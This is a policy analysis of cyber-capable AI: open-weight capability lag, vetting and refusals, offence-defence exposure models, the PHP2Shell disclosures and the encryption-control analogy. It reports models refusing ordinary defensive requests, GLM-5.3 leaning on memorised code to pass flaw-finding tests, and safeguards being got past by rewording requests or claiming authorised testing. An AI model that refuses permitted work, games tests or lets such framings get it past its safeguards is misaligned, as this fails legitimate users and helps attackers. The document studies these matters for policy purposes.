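A defender whose request is refused can run an open-weight model on its own servers, as Hugging Face did. Cisco Talos describes three other options. One is to rent servers for the model, which avoids buying hardware, but the data still leaves the organisation and the host may add its own filters. In the test by Saebo and colleagues, all ten refusals of requests to the open-weight model MiMo V2.6 Pro came from the company hosting it.

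A team can also use a hosted model for most work and automatically send refused requests to a smaller model that it controls. This would have suited the tests by Wang and colleagues, where the best model refused only one case in ten. Finally, organisations in the same industry can pay for a shared model, though they would all need it at once if the whole industry were attacked.

All these options work best if someone has published the weights of a capable model, so refusals give defenders a good reason to want such models to exist. It is less clear how capable the models need to be. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, GLM-5.1 came close to the best hosted models, which suggests that defenders lose little by falling back on an open-weight model. But no model found and repaired everything on even one of the ten computers, so better models would help investigators, and better open-weight models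 would help those who cannot use hosted ones.

Cisco Talos also advises security teams to record how often their models refuse. A team could then see whether most refusals involve exploits, which may call for vetted access, or ordinary analysis, for which switching to another hosted model might be enough.

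## How long restrictions keep a capability from attackers

Defenders can fall back on an open-weight model when a hosted one refuses, but attackers can download the same model. Restricting a hosted model therefore keeps its abilities from attackers only until someone publishes weights that match it, or until attackers find a way into the hosted model. The wait for a matching open-weight model is called the capability lag, and most 2026 estimates of it for cyber abilities are between four and seven months.

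### AISI's July study

In July, AISI compared two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, with a series of closed ones. GLM-5.2 is the model Hugging Face used in its investigation. For each open-weight model, the researchers looked for closed models with similar results and counted the months between the release dates.

AISI began with 70 short tasks in skills such as reverse engineering, cryptography, attacking websites and exploiting flaws. Eighteen of the tasks needed a technical background but little security experience, 25 needed one to three years of experience, 19 needed three to ten years, and eight needed more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI now has 96 tasks but used 70 to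 compare the results with earlier ones. When it ran all 96 and let the models work 20 times as long, each open model still matched the same closed ones.

The researchers also had the models attack simulated networks, including "The Last Ones", which imitates a company network of about 20 machines. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the best closed models at the time. On this network, GLM-5.2's lag therefore fits AISI's headline figure of four to seven months, but V4-Pro was further behind.

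AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it doesn't know how to carry out the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. The networks are easier to attack than many real ones because they have no security staff or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for setting off alerts.

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag seems to have shortened. It may be slightly shorter than measured, because the testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

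Open models were also cheaper to run. A full-length attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other companies, so real costs may differ. At these prices, an attacker or a defender could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, which might make up for some of the difference in skill.

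AISI warned that its result did not show when open models would match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. Those two closed models, both released in April, had brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had measured. GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models released before those two.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, reached a similar result in its own tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's cyber abilities level with those of Opus 4.6, but its overall abilities closer to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. General estimates of how far open models lag can therefore overstate the lag in cybersecurity.

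### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by the 27th. On the 23rd, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. They used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test built on 41 real flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model is told about each flaw and has to exploit it, earning credit for each stage it reaches, from reproducing a crash to running any code on the victim's machine.

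Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But it never reached the last stage, which the best American models reached for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results show the models' ability rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven. If attempts are independent, an attacker with a one-in-ten chance on each attempt has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. In a real company, though, the failed attempts might alert someone.

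These results show that a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when the best models are improving quickly, although the difference in this case shrank within weeks.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws on which Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. These are the developer's own figures, and SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) notes that the model did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests.

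Anthropic then compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), its researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues write that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. It also reports a separate test of 100 tasks, in which GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%.

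Anthropic has a commercial interest in portraying an open rival as dangerous, but CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model it had evaluated for cyber work. EconoTimes reports that CAISI's combined results put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models, which by then included successors to Mythos Preview.

GLM-5.3 thus came close to Mythos Preview at turning flaws into working exploits, and its weights were public less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It is less clear how well GLM-5.3 can carry out a long attack. The security research firm Irregular tested it on 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which each step depends on earlier ones. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that it completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight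 model. In those three, it broke into an application, used it to reach internal services, moved between machines and extracted the target data. Irregular had first seen progress of this kind in GPT-5.2, a closed model eight months older than GLM-5.3. That eight-month gap would fit AISI's finding that open models are further behind on long attacks than on short tasks.

Irregular also found a problem with tests of flaw-finding. When it planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, the model used its memory of the original code in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Sometimes this gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it confirmed what the model had already found. A flaw that has always been in a program would not differ from the code the model remembers, so these tests may overstate how well a model finds new flaws. Closed models also use their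 memory this way, so the problem probably distorts the measured lag between open and closed models less than it distorts their scores.

The main estimates compare as follows.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, simulated network | None (below Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |
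| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber tests | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, cyber tests, reported by EconoTimes | Trend of the best US models | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Fasano and colleagues, exploit tests | Mythos Preview (slightly ahead) | 4 to 5 months |

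Ee and Kraprayoon's estimate of about eight months now looks too long, at least for writing exploits. If the lag is four or five months, a 30-day government review before defenders get a model uses up a fifth to a quarter of their head start.

### Which models attackers use

The lag delays only those attackers who can't already use the hosted model. Some attackers open an account and disguise their purpose, some may steal an account, and others run an open-weight model or use no AI at all. The size of each group is hard to measure. Anthropic and OpenAI can search their own records for misuse, but no provider can see what a criminal does with a private copy of GLM-5.3. Providers' reports will therefore tend to overstate the share of attackers who use hosted models. Stolen accounts are also easy to miss, because the activity appears under the owner's name.

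Uren describes a case from June in which the research group OALABS obtained the working directory of a young man in Addis Ababa who had used two hosted models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. His instructions were often vague, but the models still looked for exposed services, identified possible flaws, wrote exploit code and collected data. He told them he was doing an authorised security test, and the few times a safeguard flagged a request, he reworded it less aggressively and carried on.

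This attacker relied on monitored services, which Saxe expects attackers to avoid, instead of waiting for open-weight models to catch up. But he was careless enough to edit his CV on the computer he was attacking from, which is how OALABS learned his name. More careful attackers may avoid monitored services, and they are less likely to leave their files where researchers can study them.

Uren thinks he could have done the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, on his own machine. Attackers now have more reason to switch to open models. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, and the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. In the November test by Saebo and colleagues, most of the closed models refused every request for an exploit. If stricter safeguards drive attackers from hosted models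 to open ones, providers will see less misuse, but there may be just as many attacks.

No restriction on models would reliably stop an attacker who has a working password, because that attacker may not need a model's help to get in. Also in June, intruders got into Klue, a business intelligence service, with an old login credential. They then stole the digital keys that linked it to its customers' other accounts, and at least five security firms lost data.

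### Whether containment is over

On 22 June 2026, the heads of six cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes countries published a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and wrote that "The timeline is not years, it is months." They urged organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install fixes faster, replace unsupported software, limit who can log in to critical systems, and rehearse for a break-in. They also wrote that adversaries were already using AI, without naming the models, and that defenders had to use it too.

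Four days later, Uren interpreted the warning as an admission that governments could no longer keep powerful offensive abilities out of the wrong hands. The agencies may believe this, but they didn't say it, and they didn't mention open-weight models or access restrictions in their statement. Their advice would make just as much sense if they thought restrictions were delaying attackers long enough to be useful.

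Uren argues that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to prepare for a time when anyone can run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and to focus on securing systems instead of on export bans and stricter guardrails.

The title of Uren's June column called the debate over Mythos "moot", which was a stronger claim than the evidence then supported. He cited an evaluation in which the open-weight Kimi 2.5 was competitive on structured tasks with closed models about two months older, but was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. He accepted that open models could not yet run a whole campaign unaided. A month later, Kimi K3 produced no complete exploits in the joint British and American test. Then GLM-5.3, which anyone could download by the end of August, nearly matched Mythos Preview. Uren was right that open models were catching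 up, but he called the debate moot about two months too early.

AISI concluded from its measurements that defenders have a "short window to prepare". AISI and Uren both want organisations to improve their basic security, but they disagree about whether a delay of a few months is worthwhile.

How useful a delay is depends on what defenders can do in the time. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox soon after it got Mythos Preview, so a four-month delay clearly helped Firefox users. It did much less for users of open-source projects whose maintainers, by November, had still not fixed most of the flaws reported to them. Developers can also restrict each new model. If the lag stays at four months and the safeguards on the hosted versions hold, defenders would get the latest abilities about four months before attackers each time. But attackers would keep everything they had gained from earlier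 open models.

### What could change the lag

Computing power is one reason the lag exists. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that American controls on chip exports have helped Anthropic and OpenAI stay ahead, though Chinese companies are finding ways around them. CEPA calls computing power "the deciding factor" now that Chinese and American models are close in ability. The lag might therefore grow if chip controls tighten, or shrink if Chinese chips improve.

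The size of the effect is uncertain. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites leading Chinese AI founders who think the shortage of computing power leaves China about two years behind the United States. The measured lag in cyber abilities is much shorter. The founders may be thinking of AI as a whole, but a developer with fewer chips also seems able to catch up faster in one area by concentrating on it.

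Copying a hosted model through distillation is another way to catch up. In September, the NSA and two other US agencies accused Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. According to CEPA, companies that signed a joint letter on open weights rejected the charge that Kimi was based on stolen material and argued that officials should not treat distillation itself as theft.

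Distillation may work poorly for the most dangerous skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at exploits. This is plausible because a rival can copy only the answers it receives, and hosted models refuse many requests for exploits. Vetting would also limit copying, since a rival cannot query a model that only approved organisations can use. Refusals and vetting might therefore lengthen the lag as well as block attackers directly.

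The development of GLM-5.3 suggests that this protection is limited. Z.ai said the model's cyber abilities had improved faster than expected during post-training, the later stage of training in which developers work on particular skills. Developers can train a model to write exploits without copying another model, because a computer can check whether an exploit works and reward the model when it does. Preventing all distillation would not stop a developer with enough computing power from doing this.

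The lag would change most if the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing their models. Both models that AISI chose as the likely leaders in July were Chinese, as were Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so for now that decision lies mostly in China. If an American developer stopped publishing, the lag would change little as long as Chinese companies published stronger models.

Cheung and Wang say Beijing has reasons to keep allowing open-weight releases, which help make up for China's shortage of computing power and give its chipmakers models to design for. But they also describe officials moving towards a tiered system in which developers could publish basic models freely, the most advanced would go through a security review, and the most sensitive would stay in China. In July, Reuters reported that officials had discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The options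 went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. EconoTimes reports that the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating or altering malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) notes that restricted exports could still go ahead with permission, and AsiaOne reports that licensing would be simpler for open-source exports. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS interprets the draft as a possible shift away from Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models.

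The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it would not affect GLM-5.3. A successor that was better at writing exploits might need a licence or fall under the prohibition. Foreigners could probably still use it on Z.ai's servers, because the draft does not count remote access as an export, though the US government did the opposite with Fable 5 in June. Attackers would then have to use a service that could monitor them, and defenders who need to keep their data in-house would be limited to older open models.

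Chinese controls would lengthen the lag only if no developer elsewhere published models as good as the Chinese ones. American companies could publish them, as Saxe wants. Even Anthropic, which keeps its own weights private, has said that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and regards those without dangerous capabilities as a public good. But a model that could close the gap in exploit writing would have the kind of ability that Anthropic considers dangerous.

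## Who gains when attackers and defenders have the same models

Open-weight developers catch up within months, so attackers eventually get models as good as the ones defenders have. But the two sides use them for different jobs, and one side may gain more. Military scholars call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence-defence balance, and researchers now apply the idea to AI.

### One tool, two jobs

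Defenders can find and fix flaws in their own source code before release, so attackers never get to use them. The National Academies, which advise the US government, say in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) that AI could favour defenders in the long run if they keep investing and coordinate their work. But the National Academies also warn that defenders must protect everything all the time, while attackers need to succeed only once.

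*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for CNAS, says the cost of running models could add to the attackers' advantage. If a thorough search of one program cost $1,000, an attacker could pay once to search the most promising target, but a company that runs 500 programs would need $500,000 to search them all. This difference matters less for widely used software, because one organisation can pay for the search and everyone gets the fix. It matters most for programs that a single hospital or factory wrote for itself.

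The balance can also change as both sides get better. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarises a 2019 cybersecurity result by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe. More investment by both attackers and defenders tends to help attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side has the same probability $p$ of finding any one of them. Defenders fix every flaw they find. On average, the number of flaws that attackers find and defenders miss is

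$$100\,p\,(1-p).$$

Attackers do best when both sides have models of intermediate strength. Attackers find few flaws with weak models, while both sides find nearly all of them with very strong models.

This assumes that every machine gets every fix. If only half the machines do, an average machine has $100\,p\,(1-p/2)$ flaws that attackers can use.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if every machine gets the fixes | Usable flaws if half the machines do |
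|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

If half the machines never get the fixes, attackers gain from every improvement in the models. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* similarly warns that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result holds only if companies invest in defence, which many hospitals and utilities don't do.

Even if every fix is installed, attackers may need only one flaw that defenders missed. When each side finds 99% of the flaws, there is still about a 63% chance that attackers know of at least one such flaw. But this calculation assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use the same model, they will probably find many of the same flaws. That overlap favours equal tools, because defenders will have fixed more of what attackers find.

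### Publishing a flaw and publishing a model

People who favour open models often point to open-source software, where publishing code seems to help security. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether the same reasoning applies to AI research by considering how much a piece of knowledge helps attackers and defenders in a particular setting.

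Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who gives two reasons why public code helps defenders more than attackers. Software flaws are hard to keep secret, and programmers who learn of a flaw can change the code. Armies, by contrast, don't publish maps of their minefields, because outsiders have little to teach them. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publishing software flaws often favours defenders, but that nobody should assume the same of AI research.

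Swire's first reason applies fairly well to model weights, since a developer that withholds them keeps the ability from others for only a few months. The second applies less well, because programmers can learn what to repair from a report of a flaw, but with a published model someone has to run it on their code, check the results and write the fixes. An attacker also has to run the model, but doesn't have to repair anything.

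### How long people are exposed

Suppose a developer has a new model that can find many old flaws. It can restrict the model to vetted defenders or release it to everyone. Three numbers, all in months, give a rough comparison:

- $L$ is the capability lag.
- $D$ is the time vetted defenders need to find the flaws and get the fixes installed.
- $E$ is the time the same work takes if everyone has the model from the start.

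Under restriction, attackers can exploit flaws only after the lag ends, if any are left. Under general release they can start at once. The time during which people are exposed is therefore

$$\text{restriction: } \max(0,\,D-L) \qquad \text{release: } E.$$

Suppose $D$ is eight months and $E$ is only four, because many more people do the work after a general release. If the lag is five months, restriction leaves people exposed for three months and release for four, so restriction is better. If the lag is two months, restriction leaves them exposed for six months and release still for four, so release is better. The two policies leave people exposed for the same time when the lag is $D-E$, or four months.

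Most measured lags, including AISI's, are at or above that figure, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives six to seven months for GLM-5.3. But nobody has measured $D$ or $E$, so the values of 8 and 4 are only examples. For open-source software, $D$ may be much longer than eight months, since maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November. If the main obstacle is a shortage of maintainers, a general release won't speed up the work much, and $E$ may be almost as long as $D$. Restriction would then be better even with a short lag.

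The model also assumes that attackers can't use the restricted AI model, that they can exploit every remaining flaw as soon as they have an equally capable one, and that each month of exposure does the same harm. Its other assumption is that the work goes no faster once the open-weight model appears.

That last assumption is too pessimistic about restriction, because other defenders can download the open-weight model as well. Suppose the remaining work then goes at the faster pace. After a lag of two months, the vetted defenders have done a quarter of the work, and everyone together finishes the rest in three months. Restriction now beats release even with the short lag. (This is a little generous, since many defenders can't run a large model on their own machines.)

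The assumption that attackers can't use the restricted model is too optimistic. If some attackers gain access on the first day, for example through a stolen account, people are exposed until defenders finish their work.

| Policy and assumptions | Months exposed if $L$ is 2 | Months exposed if $L$ is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| General release | 4 | 4 |
| Restriction, defenders' pace never changes | 6 | 3 |
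| Restriction, pace doubles when the open-weight model appears | 3 | 1.5 |
| The same, but attackers use the restricted model from the start | 5 | 6.5 |

If attackers already have access to the restricted model, a longer lag makes things worse, because most defenders must wait longer for a model that attackers are already using. The choice between the policies therefore depends at least as much on how well vetting and account security work as on how fast open models catch up. But the last row overstates the harm from a few break-ins, because an intruder with one stolen account can do much less than thousands of criminals with their own copies.

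Months of exposure are also only a rough measure of harm. A month in which attackers can shut down a power grid is worse than a year in which they can deface websites. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings of "offense-defense balance", including the amount of damage and the difficulty of attacking. It argues that finding ways to shift the balance towards defence is probably more useful than asking which side it favours. In this model, the safest way to do that is to shorten $D$, by admitting more vetted defenders or paying people to write fixes.

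### Fixes that help attackers

Attackers can work backwards from a published fix to find the flaw, then exploit it until users receive the new version. The delay between the fix and the update is part of the patch gap. Attackers can take advantage of it most easily in open-source projects, where anyone can read a change before it ships.

Ament, Edelman and Barry, who work with the research group Epoch AI, tested whether an open-weight model could use public security fixes to build working exploits (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). They took the six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October and gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each version came out. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that could steal a file from anyone who visited it.

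GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including early trials and a realistic test environment. A criminal would have to pay some of these costs too, but could then reuse the setup for each new version. The researchers described the work to the model as a security exercise, and no provider blocked it.

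Ament and colleagues spent about as much trying to attack Google's Chrome browser and failed. They don't find this very reassuring, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. To attack the most recent Firefox versions, the model had to find and use a second, unpublished flaw as well as a newly fixed one. They reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, making further attacks of this kind harder. Mozilla had already searched Firefox with Mythos Preview months earlier, so an outside team with an open model may have found something that the restricted model missed, unless the flaw was newer than that search.

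Both browsers now ship updates every week, but if an attack takes 12 hours to build, attackers could use it for days before the next update. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they can deploy them, to move them more quickly from test versions to final ones, and to avoid publishing fixes together for flaws that attackers could combine. Keeping the source code secret offers only partial protection, since Anthropic has shown that Mythos can identify what changed in a Windows update. The researchers had not tested open-weight models on that task.

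The study makes no claim about whether open models favour attackers overall. Mozilla could run the same test on each new version before publishing it, and $1,000 a time is a small cost for a browser with 200 million users. But the study shows a weakness in giving defenders a head start, because early access produces many fixes and each one may give attackers a clue. The danger may last only days for browsers that update themselves, but other software can stay unpatched for years.

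### PHP2Shell and "Black October"

The largest test of this in 2026 involved PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. On 21 October its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. Other disclosures came within days of it, including one affecting GitLab, a service for storing and managing code. Node.js, another widely used tool for running websites, had announced a security release for the same day (Redmond, 2026, *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*).

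PHP's developers had known about one of the two flaws since an outside audit in 2024. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that they couldn't agree on how to repair it, and the work stalled for months. Every option seemed likely to break existing software or create new problems, and nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server.

That changed on 11 August 2026, when the security firm Calif reported the flaws. Whittaker (2026) says in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the firm had built working exploits with the help of AI. Calif credited another researcher with finding the flaws first, and OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found them in their own audits. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, made fixing them its top priority.

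A working exploit persuaded maintainers to fix a flaw they had left alone for two years. This supports practitioners who complain when models refuse to write exploits, but not the claim that they need open weights. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that the discovery came through OpenAI's Patch the Planet, which gave open-source projects access to the company's restricted models. It is also unclear how much of the work the AI did. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) says researchers found the flaws "partly with an OpenAI model".

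The PHP Foundation spent ten weeks preparing the release and gave the largest web hosts the fixes in advance. This worked until the final days, when rumours spread on social media and Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit. Then Chainguard, a software distributor, released the fix early. The foundation complained that attackers could now study it while most users were still waiting.

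Some attackers knew about the flaws even earlier. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports attempts to exploit them on 17 October, four days before the release. Whittaker thinks skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. OpenAI's claim fits the known dates, but nobody has established when these attackers first learned of the flaws or whether they used AI.

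The fixes spread slowly outside the large hosts. On 22 October, Censys, a company that scans the internet, found more than 41 million PHP services running affected versions and about one million running a fixed one (Greig, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, 2026). The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) announced fixes for versions 8.2 to 8.5, but older versions no longer receive any. Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of all vulnerable systems might not get a patch.

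Attackers tried to exploit PHP2Shell immediately. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that Cloudflare counted millions of attempts within a day, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed. Most of the exploits in circulation worked only in a laboratory, because ordinary servers randomise where they keep data in memory, so attackers can't tell which locations to target. This protection may not hold for long, because the security firm VulnCheck found a way around it. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported late in October that attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers.

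Much of the known harm came from precautions. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, Japanese banks suspended online services, and some parts of Wikipedia went down until their operators could install the fix.

Whittaker credits the coordinated release with preventing a wave of break-ins, but also thinks everyone was lucky that the flaws were so hard to exploit. Troy Hunt, who runs a service that tracks stolen data, gives the response less credit in *Weekly Update 527* (Hunt, 2026). He points out that huge numbers of neglected sites stayed unpatched, and attackers didn't take those over either. This is a strong argument that, at least in the first week, it mattered more that the flaws were hard to exploit than that sites were patched quickly. If so, better models could remove much of that protection, because writing reliable exploits is one of the skills they have improved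 at most.

The repairs were also incomplete. On 19 November, PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws, including one that the October fix had not fully removed, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced an emergency or had overreacted. Whittaker reports that the PHP Foundation receives more and more bug reports but has about the same number of contributors.

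### Would an open Mythos have been manageable?

A few weeks before the PHP release, Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, argued that fears about Mythos Preview were exaggerated. By then GLM-5.3, which he considered equally capable, had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence of new harm. He claimed that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents, but thought they would speed up an existing trend rather than create a new kind of danger.

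Lambert revisited his view on 30 October, after the wave of disclosures. He still largely held it but admitted he was nervous about it. He accepted that "fine" was a poor word for an expensive, forced change in how companies maintain software, and he gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability. He still rejected stronger language, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin's warning that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of Mythos.

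The weeks after GLM-5.3's release are a poor guide to what would have happened if Mythos had been released with open weights in April. When GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had already had Mythos Preview for nearly five months, and Mozilla alone had fixed hundreds of flaws. In April, criminals could have searched for those flaws before Mozilla fixed them, and for the PHP flaws four months before serious repairs began. Some break-ins also take months to discover, so some from those weeks may still be unknown.

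Lambert's better evidence is that attackers didn't take over millions of unpatched PHP servers, even though the fix had been published and exploit code was circulating. The open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported and maintainers had not yet patched also led to no known disaster. He also points out that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. Someone using the Firefox exploit, for instance, would have to get people to visit the malicious page.

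His expectation of faster attacks of a familiar kind resembles a prediction in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*. Frank Teruel of the security firm Arkose Labs said in July that hackers would probably spend the next few months using AI to make their existing operations cheaper before trying new techniques. If so, the absence of a disaster in the first two months is weak evidence about the following year. The evidence so far counts against the most alarming predictions about open-weight models, but it doesn't show that releasing Mythos Preview's weights in April would have been harmless.

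### Why biology is different

Cybersecurity defenders can copy a fix to millions of machines in a day, if the owners let them. A vaccine can't reach people that quickly, because scientists have to develop it, test it on people and manufacture it, and then health workers have to give it to each patient.

A stronger model may not help defenders much against biological threats. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable model for predicting proteins might not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. It notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe found the balance between attack and defense differs greatly between technologies, and it considers biotechnology an area where attackers may have such a large advantage that spreading capable models is an unacceptable risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites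 one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

In the exposure model, $D$ and $E$ would both be long, and probably close together, because giving everyone the AI model wouldn't shorten clinical trials or build factories. General release would then give defenders little to offset what it gave attackers. But a restriction of only a few months would end long before the defences were ready. Biological defence would therefore need either much longer restrictions or measures that don't depend on knowing the biological agent in advance, such as better ventilation and early detection of outbreaks.

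## Where the comparison with encryption holds and where it fails

EFF compared the June 2026 export order with the encryption controls it had fought in court in the 1990s. It argued that restrictions on AI models raise the same free-speech concerns, and that other developers were already closing the gap with Mythos. Moussouris joked about reviving the 1990s protest T-shirts, this time to declare the words "fix this code" a munition. *Washington Calls AI a Weapon* (2026), by the security firm LMG Security, concludes that a ban moves a capability elsewhere instead of removing it.

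*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) makes a more careful version of the comparison. It says the encryption controls failed because knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, and that open-weight models raise the same problem in a new form. "Failed" is too strong for controls that kept strong encryption out of most popular software for years. The point about copying is sound for published weights, but the June order restricted two hosted models, which nobody outside Anthropic could copy. Many advocates move between published weights and hosted models without saying so.

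### Foreign products and the people who look for them

The encryption controls worked mainly on people who didn't care enough to look for a foreign product. A restriction on American models wouldn't stop attackers this way, because someone who wants to break into companies will download whichever model does the job. It is more likely to hold back defenders who don't look for alternatives, such as a hospital's IT staff who use whatever their software supplier provides.

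In another respect, foreign availability was a stronger argument in the 1990s. A determined foreigner could then get encryption about as good as anything sold in the United States. In April 2026, an attacker could not download a model as good as Mythos Preview, so foreign availability was a weak argument against restricting it. The argument had become strong by September, because GLM-5.3 came close to matching Mythos Preview at writing exploits and its weights were public by the end of August.

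Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* adds that the risk from releasing a model depends on the attacker as well as the date. Releasing a model adds little risk if comparable ones are already available. But a state may have strong closed models of its own, so a release that changes nothing for it could still greatly help a small criminal group that depends on what others publish.

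### The burden on people nobody meant to stop

This part of the comparison holds best. Most people who used export-grade encryption were of no interest to intelligence agencies, and many defenders whose requests AI models refuse are doing ordinary work. In the November test by Saebo and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 refused about half of the requests to find and explain a flaw. An open-weight alternative reduces the burden of such refusals, but only for defenders who can run it or pay someone else to.

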